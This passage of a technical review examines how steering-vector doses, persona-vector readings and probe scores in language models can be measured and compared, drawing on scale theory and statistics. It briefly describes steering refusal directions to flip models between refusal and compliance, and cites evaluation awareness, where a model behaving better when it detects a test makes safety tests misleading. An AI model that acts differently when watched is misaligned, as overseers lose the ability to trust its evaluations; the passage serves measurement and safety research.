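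Researchers usually steer at earlier layers, where they have to estimate the effect. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) uses a common measure, the slope of the best-fit line relating the steering coefficient to the average log-odds of the desired answer against its opposite. The slope summarizes the effect per unit of the coefficient, even when that effect varies. If coefficients of −1, 0 and 1 give average log-odds of −2, 1 and 2, the slope is 2, although the first step added 3 and the second added 1.

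### Raw and normalised doses

The usual steering vector is a difference between two average activations, so its length depends on the prompts used to compute it. *Genesis Steering* (2026) compared refusal vectors in Tülu-3-8B with lengths from 2.8 to 5.9. The step size (the coefficient times the vector's length) needed to flip a typical prompt between refusal and compliance varied little across vectors, so the coefficient needed depended mainly on the vector's length. If vectors of length 3 and 6 both work at a step of 6, their coefficients are 2 and 1, and the longer one looks twice as efficient regardless of its direction.

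Comparisons between models are harder, because the activations differ in size as well. Wu and colleagues mainly studied this problem in their audit of 17 models, where they also found bell-shaped number neurons. To steer a model towards a concept such as Paris, they subtracted the average activation on neutral sentences from the average on sentences about Paris. In the raw version of the experiment, they added a fixed multiple of this difference, d, at a fixed relative depth and recorded the probability of the concept's first token. The effect grew steadily with model size across five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, so larger models appeared easier to steer.

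But the same raw coefficient gave each model a different push. The length of d was between 0.12 and 0.27 of the length of the activation, with no clear relation to model size. Wu and colleagues therefore switched to a normalised injection,

h′ = h + c‖h‖d̂,

where ‖h‖ is the length of the activation and d̂ is d scaled to length 1. The step now has length c‖h‖. With c = 0.2 and an activation of length 100, it is 20 in any model, however long d is. Doubling all of a model's activations doubles the step too, so c doesn't depend on their arbitrary overall scale.

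The normalised coefficient c measures the size of a step on a ratio scale, so "twice the dose" has a clear geometric meaning. It may not measure the step's effect as well. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that equal values of c may not be equal doses in practice. On the few tokens with massive activations, for instance, ‖h‖ mostly reflects one dominant component, so a step that is a modest fraction of ‖h‖ could be huge compared with the rest of the activation.

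They also measured the log-probability of words such as "Paris" and "Eiffel" minus that of words for a matched concept such as Tokyo, instead of the probability of a first token. And they chose the layer and the value of c on some concepts and measured the effect on others. In the corrected experiment, steering worked at every model size, but the effect showed no clear trend with size. It rose by 0.31 for each doubling, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.11 to +0.73.

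The interval is probably too narrow for a claim about model size. It comes from resampling the 24 concepts while keeping the same five models, which are separate training runs. From the smallest model to the largest, the average effects were 9.4, 17.2, 6.9, 13.2 and 13.1. An ordinary regression on these five averages gives nearly the same slope, with a standard error of about 1.25, so a substantial trend in either direction remains possible.

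### What the decomposition shows

Wu and colleagues then tested which correction had removed the trend. They kept the contrast measure and the 24 concepts, and tried all four combinations of raw or normalised units with a fixed or selected layer and strength. None gave a significant slope. With raw units and fixed settings, the slope was +0.22 (interval −0.02 to +0.62), and with both corrections it was +0.31 (−2.87 to +4.05). They conclude that the apparent growth occurs only when raw units, the first-token measure and fixed settings are used together.

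That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. All four combinations already use the corrected measure, so they can't show what normalising the units would do to the original first-token result. An interval that only just includes zero doesn't show that the slope has disappeared. The decomposition was also less precise than the main analysis, because it used three test prompts per concept instead of six. The displaced fraction rose and fell as size increased, so it can't by itself explain an effect that only rose. The audit does establish that the same raw coefficient produces different interventions in different models, which is enough to make a scaling law in raw units untrustworthy.

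### Why a larger dose can do less

In the normalised experiments, the effect rose with c, peaked at a low or intermediate value that varied between models, and then fell. For example, Wu and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B for a two-sentence story while steering it with the Paris direction. At c = 0.2, the story had a Parisian street and the Eiffel Tower outside the heroine's window. At c = 0.35, the model wrote "Parisian" over and over.

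Competition between words is part of the explanation. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) analyses this competition in a simplified model without normalisation, where each word's raw output score changes in proportion to the steering strength, at a rate that depends on the word. Suppose a model can output "fine", "happy" or "ecstatic", with probabilities of 0.9, 0.09 and 0.01, and each unit of a joy direction adds 0, 1 and 2 to their respective scores.

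| Dose | P("fine") | P("happy") | P("ecstatic") | P(either joyful word) | Log-odds of "happy" against "fine" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.090 | 0.010 | 0.100 | −2.3 |
| 2 | 0.426 | 0.315 | 0.259 | 0.574 | −0.3 |
| 4 | 0.025 | 0.138 | 0.837 | 0.975 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 0.000 | 0.003 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 5.7 |

"Happy" becomes more likely and then less likely, because "ecstatic" overtakes it. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the probabilities of most words rise and then fall like this in their model, while the total probability of the target concept keeps rising along an S-shaped curve. The log-odds in the last column rise by exactly 1 per unit of steering strength throughout. So whether doubling the steering strength doubles the effect depends on which effect we measure, and the log-odds between two fixed answers are the best candidate for a unit.

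Normalisation spoils even the log-odds in a real model. Take an activation h = (0, 1), a steering vector v = (1, 0), and a later layer that scales the result to length 1 and adds up its two entries to get the log-odds of an answer. A dose of α then gives

(α + 1)/√(α² + 1),

which is 1 with no steering, 1.41 at a dose of 1, 1.34 at a dose of 2 and 1.21 at a dose of 4. Doubling the dose from 1 to 2 reduces the effect, because the growing first entry squeezes out the second, which was contributing to the same answer. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that, for very large doses in a standard transformer, the output scores depend only on v and no longer on the prompt at all. Any further increase then has almost no effect.

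Damage, measured as the rise in the model's average prediction error on its training data, follows a different curve. In the simplified model, it is proportional to α² for small doses, so doubling a small dose quadruples it. In experiments on eleven language models, Taimeskhanov and colleagues found the same U-shape around zero and a plateau at large doses. The probability of the concept mostly followed an S-curve, except in some cases where the model began repeating punctuation.

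### Ratios of effects and ratios of doses

If the dose-response curve isn't straight, a claim like "steering works twice as well here as there" depends on the dose at which the effects were measured. Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, measured whole dose-response curves in two settings, ordinary chat and a loop in which the model uses tools. Researchers had previously compared the settings by dividing one effect by the other at a single dose. In all five cases where Pinto could score this ratio reliably, it was above 1 at some doses and below 1 at others. For Llama-3.1-8B, it ranged from 0.07 to 1.11.

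Pharmacologists avoid this confusion by separating *potency*, how little of a drug is needed for a given effect, from *efficacy*, how large the effect can get. If two drugs have the same maximum effect but one needs twice the dose to reach any given effect, the ratio of the weaker drug's effect to the stronger's is small at low doses and close to 1 at high ones, although their potencies always differ by a factor of two. Pinto therefore compares the doses at which each curve reaches half its maximum effect. In Gemma-3-12B, this dose was about 2,320 in chat and 1,434 with tools, so the dose needed with tools was 62 per cent of the dose needed in chat, a ratio that doesn't depend on the unit of dose.

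The method also needs only an ordinal scale of effects, because we only have to recognise when two doses produce the same effect. But in three of the five cases, the gap between the two curves changed with the level of response at which Pinto measured it, so the midpoints don't summarise the whole difference.

The unit of dose also matters when comparing models. The chat midpoints of the six cases that passed Pinto's checks differed by a factor of up to 479. After Pinto divided each midpoint by the length of that model's activations, the factor fell to 22, or to 2.7 without Gemma. Normalising by length removed most of the difference in scale, but it can't be relied on to equalise doses, since Gemma still differed widely from the other models.

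### Does the effect pick out one direction?

Defining a direction by its effect works only if different directions have different effects. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that different directions often have the same effect. For small doses, the change in the output is approximately αJv, where the matrix J contains the rate at which each output score changes with each entry of the activation. If some vector v₀ has no effect, so that Jv₀ = 0, then v and v + v₀ have the same effect.

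For example, suppose the output depends only on the first two of three activation entries. Steering with (1, 0, 0) then has the same effect as steering with (1, 0, 5), although the cosine between the two vectors is only 0.2 and the second is 5.1 times as long. If both were scaled to the same length, the second would look about a fifth as effective, only because most of its length is in the third entry, which doesn't affect the output.

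Venkatesh and Kurapath tested this on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B with five traits, including formality and truthfulness. They added random directions at right angles to each steering vector and scored the output with classifiers. The scores differed on average by about 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, below the 0.2 they treat as negligible. They also built a second vector for each trait from the direction of greatest variation in the activations. The cosine between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but the scores differed by at most about 0.25 standard deviations.

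These vectors produced indistinguishable classifier scores but different raw output scores for the next token. Venkatesh and Kurapath found that adding a perpendicular vector of the same length changed the raw scores considerably. For truthfulness in Qwen, it moved them by a distance of 118, slightly more than the 113 that separated steering from no steering. In a further test on different kinds of prompt, the classifier scores for truthfulness and agreeableness also differed by about 0.7 standard deviations, which they attribute to noisy classifiers. A small difference between two vectors is informative only when each has a clear effect of its own. Their estimate that 86 to 94 per cent of directions are inert is based on how little the activations vary along them. As Guo and colleagues argued, that doesn't show what happens when an experimenter pushes along those directions.

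The argument still limits what a direction's name can mean, because many vectors can have the same effect on one measured behaviour, and their other effects may differ. *Mechanistic Tomography* (Erramilli, 2026) shows this in a small transformer trained on tokens from two independent hidden processes, where the correct belief about each process is known. Steering with a deliberately mixed estimate and direction cut the squared error on the target belief from 25.0 to 4.8, close to the 3.6 from a clean version. But the movement of the unrelated belief rose from 0.037 to 0.079. Someone who measured only the target belief would have judged the steering successful and given the direction the wrong name.

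One can narrow the class by requiring that the direction not affect other named behaviours. The causal inner product uses this requirement to connect a word-pair direction to an intervention. The result then depends on which behaviours are named.

### An average unit may fit no prompt

The same vector can also have different effects on different prompts. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested steering in Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Steering usually worked on average, but on some questions it did almost nothing or pushed the model towards the opposite answer.

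If a dose changes the log-odds on three questions by +3, +1 and −1, its average effect is +1. Calling that dose "one unit" is correct only for the second question. On the third, a larger dose would reduce the behaviour, a reversal that can't happen at the output layer.

Braun found two signs in the training data that a steering vector would be reliable. Steering was more reliable when the differences between the positive and negative activations in each training pair pointed in similar directions, and when the positive and negative activations were well separated along the steering vector. Braun's explanation is that an unreliable vector is a straight-line approximation to something curved. If a behaviour is represented along a curve, as the months are, a single direction might lead towards it from one starting point and away from it from another.

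Braun also built vectors from seven styles of prompt. The vectors pointed in different directions but performed about equally well, and they tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviours. This agrees with Venkatesh and Kurapath's claim that steering success doesn't identify a unique vector. It also suggests that reliability depends more on the behaviour than on how the vector is built.

### Testing whether effects add

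None of this rules out a useful unit over a limited range, since many curved responses are nearly straight near zero. Erramilli treats the question as one of prediction. Suppose an intervention changes components 2 and 5 of a network by amounts a₂ and a₅. An additive map predicts a response of

a₂x₂ + a₅x₅,

where x₂ and x₅ are the effects per unit of each component. A researcher estimates the x's from some interventions and uses them to predict the results of others. If the predictions fail, she adds terms such as a₂a₅, which allow one component's effect to depend on the other.

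An intervention can be too large or too small to give a trustworthy unit. The response to a step of size ε has a linear part proportional to ε and a curved part roughly proportional to ε². Dividing the response by ε to get an effect per unit leaves an error from the curved part that grows with ε. But dividing by a very small ε magnifies any fixed measurement error.

In GPT-2-small, the effects of removing attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, did not add up. The test sentences mention two people, such as Alice and Bob, and stop just before naming the person Alice gives something to, so the model should continue with "Bob". Earlier work had identified groups of heads that contribute to this answer. Removing the primary group lowered the model's preference for Bob over Alice by 0.46, and removing a backup group lowered it by 0.35. If the effects were additive,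 removing both would lower it by 0.81. The actual drop was 1.87, because the backup group matters most when the primary group is missing. Another group suppresses names that the primary heads have copied, and its effect depended even more on the primary heads. Accounting for these two interactions reduced the average prediction error on held-out combinations of removed heads from 0.386 to 0.259.

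The result for Qwen-2.5-7B was different. Erramilli steered the model along eight directions, one at each of eight layers, that separate harmful from harmless prompts. The measured response was the log-probability of four refusal openings minus that of four compliant openings. An additive map fitted at steering scales of 0.5 and 1.0 predicted responses at 0.75, for new combinations of directions and new prompts, with an R² of 0.983. Adding all 28 pairwise products barely changed the average error. The estimated change was −0.3 per cent, with an interval from −3.6 to +5.7 per cent, where positive values favour the products.

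This is good evidence that the contributions of the eight directions add, but only over a narrow range. The test scale lies between the two scales used for fitting. The reported error and R² together imply that the responses had a standard deviation of only about 0.036, whereas the proposed unit is a change of 1 in log-odds. Curvature too slight to detect in such small changes could still matter over a full unit.

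The map also includes corrections for scale, so its success doesn't show that doubling every dose doubles the response. In the small transformer from the earlier example, effects predicted from gradients were too large at a scale of 8, and multiplying them all by one fitted constant raised the average R² from 0.82 to 0.96. If the constant varies with scale, the effects of different components can add at each scale even if none is proportional to its dose.

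Additivity also depends on which components we choose. Erramilli used a compiled network that detects the sequence "A followed by B". An additive map worked perfectly when one coordinate recorded whether the sequence was present. When the coordinates recorded only "previous token is A" and "current token is B", an additive map explained about half of the variation, and the product of the two coordinates explained the rest.

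### What additivity would license

Suppose experiments showed that, for one direction, layer and kind of prompt, the effects of steering steps on the log-odds of "yes" against "no" add up for steps of up to a fifth of the activation's length. Within that range, we could say that one step has twice the effect of another, whatever the length of v, and predict the effect of a step that nobody had tried. If the effects of several directions also added to one another, we could replace two units of one direction with two units of another and expect the same log-odds.

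These conclusions apply only to what the experiments covered. In the Paris example, the text was fluent at a steering strength of 0.2 times the activation's length and useless at 0.35 times. A different kind of prompt may need its own test, and so may the same model in a tool-using loop.

The unit measures changes in the model's tendency to give one answer rather than another. Even if it holds on every prompt we care about, someone would still have to show that this tendency tracks deceptiveness, or whatever property the direction is named after.

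The unit also measures only what the experimenter adds, not how much was there before. If an activation starts with s units of the property, adding one or two units gives s + 1 or s + 2, and adding more doesn't determine s. Adding two units triples the property if s is 1 but increases it by a fifth if s is 10. We could set s to zero where "yes" and "no" are equally likely, but rewording a question can move that point, as Villuri and colleagues found with their margins. So the added amount could be on a ratio scale, while the property is at best on an interval scale.

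## Trait directions: comparing average readings

When researchers steer a model with a trait direction, they measure only the amount they add. To find out whether training has made a model more sycophantic, they take readings along a sycophancy direction on many prompts, before and after training, and compare the averages. An average depends on the spacing of the readings as well as their order, so the comparison usually requires more than an ordinal scale, though there is an exception that researchers can check for.

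The best-known trait directions are *persona vectors*, which Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced in *Persona Vectors* (2025) for traits such as evil, sycophancy and a tendency to invent facts.

### Building and reading a persona vector

In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) describe and reuse the recipe. They write one instruction that elicits a trait and another that suppresses it, then have the model respond to 20 prompts under five phrasings of each instruction. A second language model, the *judge*, scores each answer from 0 to 100 for how strongly it expresses the intended trait, and again for coherence. They discard answers that score below a threshold on either measure. The persona vector v is the average activation over the remaining answers that express the trait, minus the average over those that suppress it.

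To measure the effect of fine-tuning, Chen and colleagues record the activation at the last token of each prompt, before the model starts its answer. If the average activation is h̄₀ before fine-tuning and h̄₁ afterwards, the shift along the trait direction is

(h̄₁ − h̄₀)·v / ‖v‖.

Since projection is linear, this equals the difference between the two average readings. Both averages must use the same v. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted vectors throughout a model's pretraining. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones, although both worked for steering.

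In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Olmo-3-7B-Instruct on advice written by people, then had the original and fine-tuned models answer the same requests for advice. They ran both sets of answers through the original model, so that only the text could change the readings. For each trait direction, they divided the difference in average reading by the standard deviation (SD) of the readings on the original model's answers. The fine-tuned model's answers averaged higher on the impolite (2.4 SD), apathetic (2.1 SD), humorous (1.6 SD) and evil (1.5 SD) directions.

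Dividing by the SD removes the arbitrary unit of the activations, but the new unit depends on how much the original model's answers varied. If that model was almost uniformly polite, a small rise in impoliteness would amount to many SDs. So we can't conclude from these figures that impoliteness rose more than apathy.

The result can also depend on which model processes the text. Kumar and colleagues took readings along the Assistant Axis, a direction from *The Assistant Axis* (2026) that tracks how close a model is to its default assistant character. One of their fine-tuned models was trained on model-written replies chosen to match the approach of human replies. When the original model processed both models' answers, the fine-tuned model's answers averaged 0.06 SD lower, a difference that comes from the change in the text. When both models processed the fine-tuned model's answers, the fine-tuned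 model's average was 0.63 SD lower because of the change in the weights. As with Chen and colleagues' measure, this second comparison relies on the direction having the same meaning after fine-tuning, and Kumar and colleagues warn that the 0.63 SD difference may partly reflect a change of coordinates.

Average readings also depend on the prompts. *The Assistant Axis* reports that a model's position depends most on the latest user message. Requests for technical explanations kept readings high, while emotional disclosures lowered them. Suppose two identical models average 10 on technical prompts and 4 on emotional ones. If one model gets 80% technical prompts and the other gets 20%, the first averages 8.8 overall and the second averages 5.2.

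### What a correlation with a judge shows

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned many models and had a judge score their answers for each trait. The correlation between a model's shift along a persona vector and its average score was between 0.76 and 0.97. This is good evidence that the readings are related to the trait as the judge scores it, which makes them useful as a warning sign. It is much weaker evidence that equal differences in the readings correspond to equal differences in the trait.

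Nobody has shown that the gap between judge scores of 20 and 40 represents as much sycophancy as the gap between 60 and 80. Suppose four models have true sycophancy levels of 1, 2, 4 and 8, and that the readings and the judge's scores both rise with the logarithm of the true level. The readings are 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the judge's scores are 20, 40, 60 and 80. The correlation is 1, but each step on either scale represents twice as much sycophancy as the step before. A perfect correlation shows that the two scales are spaced alike, but equal steps on them may still represent unequal differences in sycophancy.

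Scores with a maximum also tend to flatten near the top. *PERSONA* (2026) steered a model along personality directions and gave it a standard questionnaire. The scores rose almost linearly with the steering coefficient, except that conscientiousness levelled off along the "dependable" direction. *PERSONA* suggests this happened because training had already made the model reliable.

Readings and judge's scores can be highly correlated and still rank models differently. Suppose three ordinary models have readings of 1, 2 and 3 and judge's scores of 3, 2 and 1, while three models trained to flatter have readings of 21, 22 and 23 and scores of 93, 92 and 91. The correlation is 0.995, although within each group the scores fall as the readings rise. Chen and colleagues found a milder version of this when they varied the system prompt. The correlation came mainly from the difference between prompts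 that encouraged a trait and prompts that discouraged it, and was weaker among prompts of the same type.

The language model that labels the replies may also have helped to build the direction. Kumar and colleagues found that the impolite direction separated contemptuous replies from others with an AUROC of 0.98, but the model that labelled the contempt had also filtered the answers used to build the directions. If it misclassified bluntness as rudeness, both the direction and the labels could contain that error.

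Their sycophancy direction did much worse, barely separating replies that challenged the user from replies that didn't (AUROC 0.57). Fine-tuning on the selected model-written replies raised constructive pushback from about 16 to 43 per cent of the cases where a judge thought it was called for, but moved the average sycophancy reading by only −0.02 SD. Someone who monitored only the average would have missed this large change in how the model treats its users, although pushing back is not simply the opposite of sycophancy.

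### When a higher average is safe

Suppose we trust the order of the readings along a sycophancy direction but know nothing about their spacing. Three answers have readings of 3, 3 and 3 before fine-tuning and 1, 1 and 10 afterwards, so the average rises from 3 to 4. If we take base-10 logarithms of the readings, which preserves their order, the average falls from 0.48 to 0.33. One answer has become more sycophantic and two less so, and we can't tell from the order alone whether the increase outweighs the decreases.

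We could compare medians instead. The median falls from 3 to 1, and it would still fall if we applied any increasing transformation to the readings. But the median would be the same if the 10 were a 2, and a safety researcher may care most about the 10.

A comparison of averages is safe if one set of readings has *first-order stochastic dominance* over the other. This means that the share of readings above any threshold is at least as large in the first set as in the second, and is larger for at least one threshold. The table compares the original readings with two possible results of fine-tuning.

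| Threshold | Share of 3, 3, 3 above it | Share of 1, 1, 10 above it | Share of 3, 4, 10 above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 3.5 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 5 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The readings 3, 4 and 10 dominate the readings 3, 3 and 3, so they have the higher average under every increasing transformation. Neither of the sets 1, 1, 10 and 3, 3, 3 dominates the other, because the first has a smaller share of readings above 2 but a larger share above 5.

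Dominance is enough because an increasing transformation can be treated as a series of upward steps, which are very small if it is smooth. A step of height k at threshold t adds k to every reading above t, so it adds k times the share above t to the average. If one set has at least as large a share above every threshold, every step adds at least as much to its average as to the other set's. Dominance is also necessary, because if the set's share is smaller at some threshold, a transformation that rises steeply there and hardly at all elsewhere gives it the lower average.

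If the two sets have the same number of readings, we can check for dominance by sorting each set and comparing the smallest readings, then the next smallest, and so on. One set dominates if it is never lower and is higher at least once. If the sets differ in size, we can plot the share of readings above each threshold for each set and see whether the two curves cross. Curves that don't cross for 100 prompts might cross for a larger sample, especially at the extremes, where there are few readings. Resampling the prompts many times shows how often the curves cross by chance.

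If fine-tuning raises the reading on every prompt in a fixed set, the new readings dominate the old ones. The new readings can also dominate when the readings on some prompts fall. For example, if the readings on three prompts go from 1, 2 and 3 to 4, 2 and 1, the new readings dominate even though the third prompt's reading fell. Dominance therefore supports a claim about the average reading, but not about each prompt.

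Partial knowledge of the spacing can help when neither set dominates. Suppose we know the direction compresses the trait, as number directions compress size. The function from readings to the trait then bends upwards or is straight, so its average over 1, 1 and 10 is at least its value at their mean of 4, which is higher than its value at 3. Fine-tuning has therefore raised the average amount of the trait, even if we don't know how strong the compression is.

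### The precedent of happiness scales

Economists have had the same problem with surveys that ask people whether they are "very happy", "pretty happy" or "not too happy". Many studies convert the answers to numbers and compare two groups' averages. Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang argue in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* (2019) that such data almost never show which group is happier on average. With three categories, researchers know only what share of each group is above each of two thresholds, so the groups' cumulative distributions of happiness could cross within a category undetected.

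A common remedy is to assume that happiness is normally distributed in each group. But unless the two groups have exactly the same SD, their curves cross, and some increasing transformation reverses the ranking. If X is normal with mean m and standard deviation s, then

average of e^(cX) = e^(cm + c²s²/2).

Suppose group A has a mean of 0.5 and an SD of 1, while group B has a mean of 0 and an SD of 1.5. With c = 1, the average of e^(cX) is e^1 ≈ 2.7 for A and e^1.125 ≈ 3.1 for B, so B now ranks as happier. If the group with the higher mean also has the larger SD, −e^(−cX) can reverse the ranking. Bond and Lang used such transformations to reverse results in nine prominent areas of happiness research.

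Activation readings are easier to check than survey answers because they are continuous and a researcher can plot the whole curve. The formula also shows how extreme a transformation would have to be to reverse the averages. Suppose the impoliteness readings in Kumar and colleagues' experiment were normal, with a mean of 0 and an SD of 1 for the original answers and a mean of 2.4 and an SD of 2 for the fine-tuned ones. The cumulative curves would cross at −2.4, with less than 1 per cent of each set below that point. The transformation −e^(−cX) would reverse the averages only if c were above 1.6, so each unit step down the scale would have to count about five times as much as the step above it. Anyone who finds that implausible can keep the original conclusion, but that judgment is not based on the readings. If the original mean were just 0.2 lower than the fine-tuned one, with the same SDs,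 c would have to be above only about 0.13, and each step would count 14 per cent more than the step above it.

### Interactions that a change of scale removes

Researchers often want to know whether fine-tuning affected one kind of prompt more than another. Statisticians call such a difference between effects an *interaction*. The psychologist Geoffrey Loftus showed in 1978 that many interactions in memory research depend on the measurement scale. Mayo-Wilson (2025), in *Measured Inference*, retells his argument with an experiment in which two groups try to recall letters after 5 and 20 seconds. Even if recall falls more steeply in group A, group B's memories could be fading faster, because recall may not be a linear function of memory strength.

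Suppose recall falls from 60 to 30 per cent in group A and from 95 to 80 per cent in group B. A's drop is twice as large as B's in percentage points, but it is smaller in log-odds (about 1.25, compared with about 1.56 for B).

The same can happen with trait readings. In the invented example below, fine-tuning raises a sycophancy reading from 1 to 2 on a factual question and from 4 to 8 on a personal one.

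| Scale | Rise on the factual question | Rise on the personal question |
|---|---|---|
| Reading x | 1 | 4 |
| log₂ x | 1 | 1 |
| −1/x | 0.5 | 0.125 |

The four readings have the same order on all three scales, but the effect is larger for the personal question on one scale, equal for both questions on another, and larger for the factual question on the third. An interaction is called *removable* if some increasing transformation can eliminate it.

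Some interactions remain under every increasing transformation of the readings. If fine-tuning raises the reading from 2 to 4 on the factual question and lowers it from 8 to 6 on the personal one, the two effects have opposite directions after any such transformation. With two kinds of question and no ties, some increasing transformation removes the interaction exactly when fine-tuning moves both readings the same way and the same question has the higher reading before and after. If the four numbers are averages over many prompts, opposite effects are guaranteed to stay opposite only if the distribution of readings after fine-tuning dominates the one before for factual questions, and the one before dominates the one after for personal questions.

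### Should the type of scale restrict the statistics?

Stevens concluded in 1946 that, strictly speaking, researchers shouldn't compute means and standard deviations from ordinal data, although he admitted that doing so often gave useful results. Later writers turned this into a rule that t-tests, which compare means, require at least interval data, and that ordinal data need rank-based tests such as the Mann–Whitney test.

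The psychometrician Frederic Lord replied in 1953 with a story about football numbers. A university machine sells numbers for players' shirts, and the first-year team complains that its numbers are too low. The numbers are only labels, so Stevens's rule forbids averaging them. A statistician averages them anyway and finds that a fair machine would almost never have given one team such low numbers. The inference is sound because the complaint is about which numbers the machine gave out, not about any quality of the players.

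Critics of Stevens have argued that statistical tests assume something about how numbers are distributed, not about what they measure. Hand thinks the dispute persists partly because researchers have different aims. A *descriptive* model summarises data or makes predictions, while a *mechanistic* model expresses a theory about what produced the data. Someone who uses average persona readings to choose which training runs to inspect can use whatever statistic predicts best. Someone who claims that a run made the model more sycophantic has to justify inferring a change in the trait from the readings. Hand also allows more freedom in looking for unexpected patterns than in testing a hypothesis.

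Mayo-Wilson calls the two camps "statistical libertarians" and "measurement bureaucrats", and thinks each is right about a different inference. In his example, a chief executive asks 50 employees to rate their satisfaction with the company's harassment policies from 1 to 7. Men average 3.2 and women 2.1, and the difference is significant on a t-test. He agrees with the libertarians that this result supports the *statistical hypothesis* that the distributions of men's and women's responses differ, and with the bureaucrats that inferring a *research hypothesis* about attitudes or future behaviour requires further assumptions.

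He says the step is mathematically valid when the research hypothesis is meaningful in the technical sense and the numbers are themselves a permissible scale for the attribute. In Loftus's case, memory strength would have to have an interval scale and recall would have to be a linear function of it.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. If every runner on one team finishes before every runner on another, we know the first team has the faster average time, even if we know only the finishing order. This is an extreme case of stochastic dominance.

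For a persona vector, this distinction separates three claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that the average reading rose, which takes only a sample of prompts and an ordinary statistical test to support. A smaller p-value strengthens only this claim. The second is that the distribution of sycophancy changed. This would follow from a change in the distribution of readings if the readings depended only on sycophancy, and in the same way before and after fine-tuning. But they may also depend on tone, format or topic, all of which fine-tuning on human advice can change. The third is that the model became more sycophantic on average, which also requires that higher readings mean more sycophancy, together with either dominance or some knowledge of the spacing.

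Switching to a rank test doesn't remove this problem. The Mann–Whitney test uses the same pairwise comparisons as AUROC, so it measures how often readings in one set are higher than readings in the other, not which set has the higher average. For example, 3 is higher than two of the three readings 1, 1 and 10, but lower than their average of 4. The test result can also be misleading about the trait if tone or topic produced the difference.

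### When a model's own ratings agree with a probe

Researchers can also support a probe reading by comparing it with a different kind of measurement. In *Quantitative Introspection in Language Models*, Martorell (2026) compared probe readings with models' self-ratings. In the first version of the study, from March 2026, LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct had 40 ten-turn conversations with a simulated user about everyday subjects such as meal planning. At each turn, Martorell separately asked the model to rate its happiness, interest, focus or impulsiveness from 0 to 9. He compared each rating with a probe reading taken before the question, along a direction built from contrasting system prompts.

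The model's top answer hardly varied, taking between one and four distinct values on average. Martorell therefore used the probability of each digit to calculate an expected rating,

0 × P(0) + 1 × P(1) + … + 9 × P(9).

If the model gives 6 a probability of 0.6 and 7 a probability of 0.4, the expected rating is 6.4.

Spearman's correlation between the expected ratings and the probe readings was 0.76 for interest, 0.68 for wellbeing, 0.51 for impulsivity and 0.40 for focus, compared with −0.11 to 0.17 for random directions. If the numbers were normally distributed, a random pair of observations would have the same order in the ratings and the readings about 78 per cent of the time at a correlation of 0.76, and about 64 per cent of the time at 0.40. Steering along each direction also moved the corresponding rating the expected way.

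A rank correlation computed from expected ratings still depends on an assumption about spacing, because the expected rating treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 8 to 9. A model that is certain of 3 has an expected rating of 3, while one that gives 1 a probability of two-thirds and 9 a probability of one-third has an expected rating of 3.67. Replacing the digits with their logarithms would reverse that order, for the same reason that it reversed the order of 3, 3, 3 and 1, 1, 10. Applying an increasing transformation to the expected ratings leaves the correlation unchanged, but relabelling the digits before averaging can change it.

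Agreement between instruments that work differently is evidence that they respond to something in common. Here it supports the claim that a higher probe reading tends to go with a higher rating. Because the correlation uses only ranks, it is not evidence that either scale has equal steps or a true zero. The common factor may also be something other than the named state. For example, a cheerful topic could raise both the happiness reading and the happiness rating through separate mechanisms. The steering result shows that the direction can influence the rating, but not that this influence explains the agreement in ordinary conversations.

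A later version of the study weakened the evidence that ratings and probe readings agree. Martorell tested eight models, each in 100 conversations. Over ten turns, the average wellbeing rating rose by 0.70 points, while the probe reading taken before the question fell by 0.63 SD. Ratings and readings also drifted in opposite directions for interest and focus. After he removed these trends, an increase of one SD in the wellbeing reading went with an increase of only 0.11 SD in the rating. For the other three concepts, the increase was 0.02 or 0.03 SD.

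The ratings agreed better with readings taken after the question, just as the model was about to answer. An increase of one SD in these readings went with an increase of 0.33 SD in the rating for wellbeing, 0.27 for interest and 0.09 for focus and impulsivity. But asking the question lowered the wellbeing reading by 2.8 SD and the interest reading by 5.3 SD, compared with readings at the start of the model's next ordinary answer. A question about length, unrelated to feelings, moved them by almost the same amounts. The ratings are therefore better evidence about the readings after a question than about the model's state during the conversation, which the study set out to measure.

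## Probe performance: comparing models and comparing variables

Researchers often treat a probe's performance over a whole dataset as a measure of how strongly a model represents something. They might compare models, concluding that a large model is more aware of being tested than a small one because its probe has a higher AUROC. Or they might compare variables, concluding that a model represents latitude better than dates because the R² is higher. Either conclusion can be wrong even if every probe works as described.

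### One score for each model

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. A model that behaves better when it detects a test would make safety tests misleading, so researchers want to know whether larger models are more aware. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, studied 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. At each layer, they built a direction by contrasting test prompts with deployment prompts, scored 400 other prompts along it and calculated the AUROC. For each model, they kept the layer whose AUROC was furthest from 0.5. They concluded that evaluation awareness rises with model size along a power law. They left out the Qwen models, which didn't follow this pattern, citing reports that Qwen had seen benchmark questions in training.

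Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, used nearly the same method on 11 models and found no such law. In Gemma 2, the best AUROC fell from 0.756 at 2 billion parameters to 0.660 at 9 billion and 0.586 at 27 billion. In Qwen 2.5, it rose, fell and partly recovered as model size increased. The highest AUROC, 0.873, came from Llama 3.2 1B. When Manek asked that model directly whether each prompt was a test, only 51 per cent of its usable answers were right.

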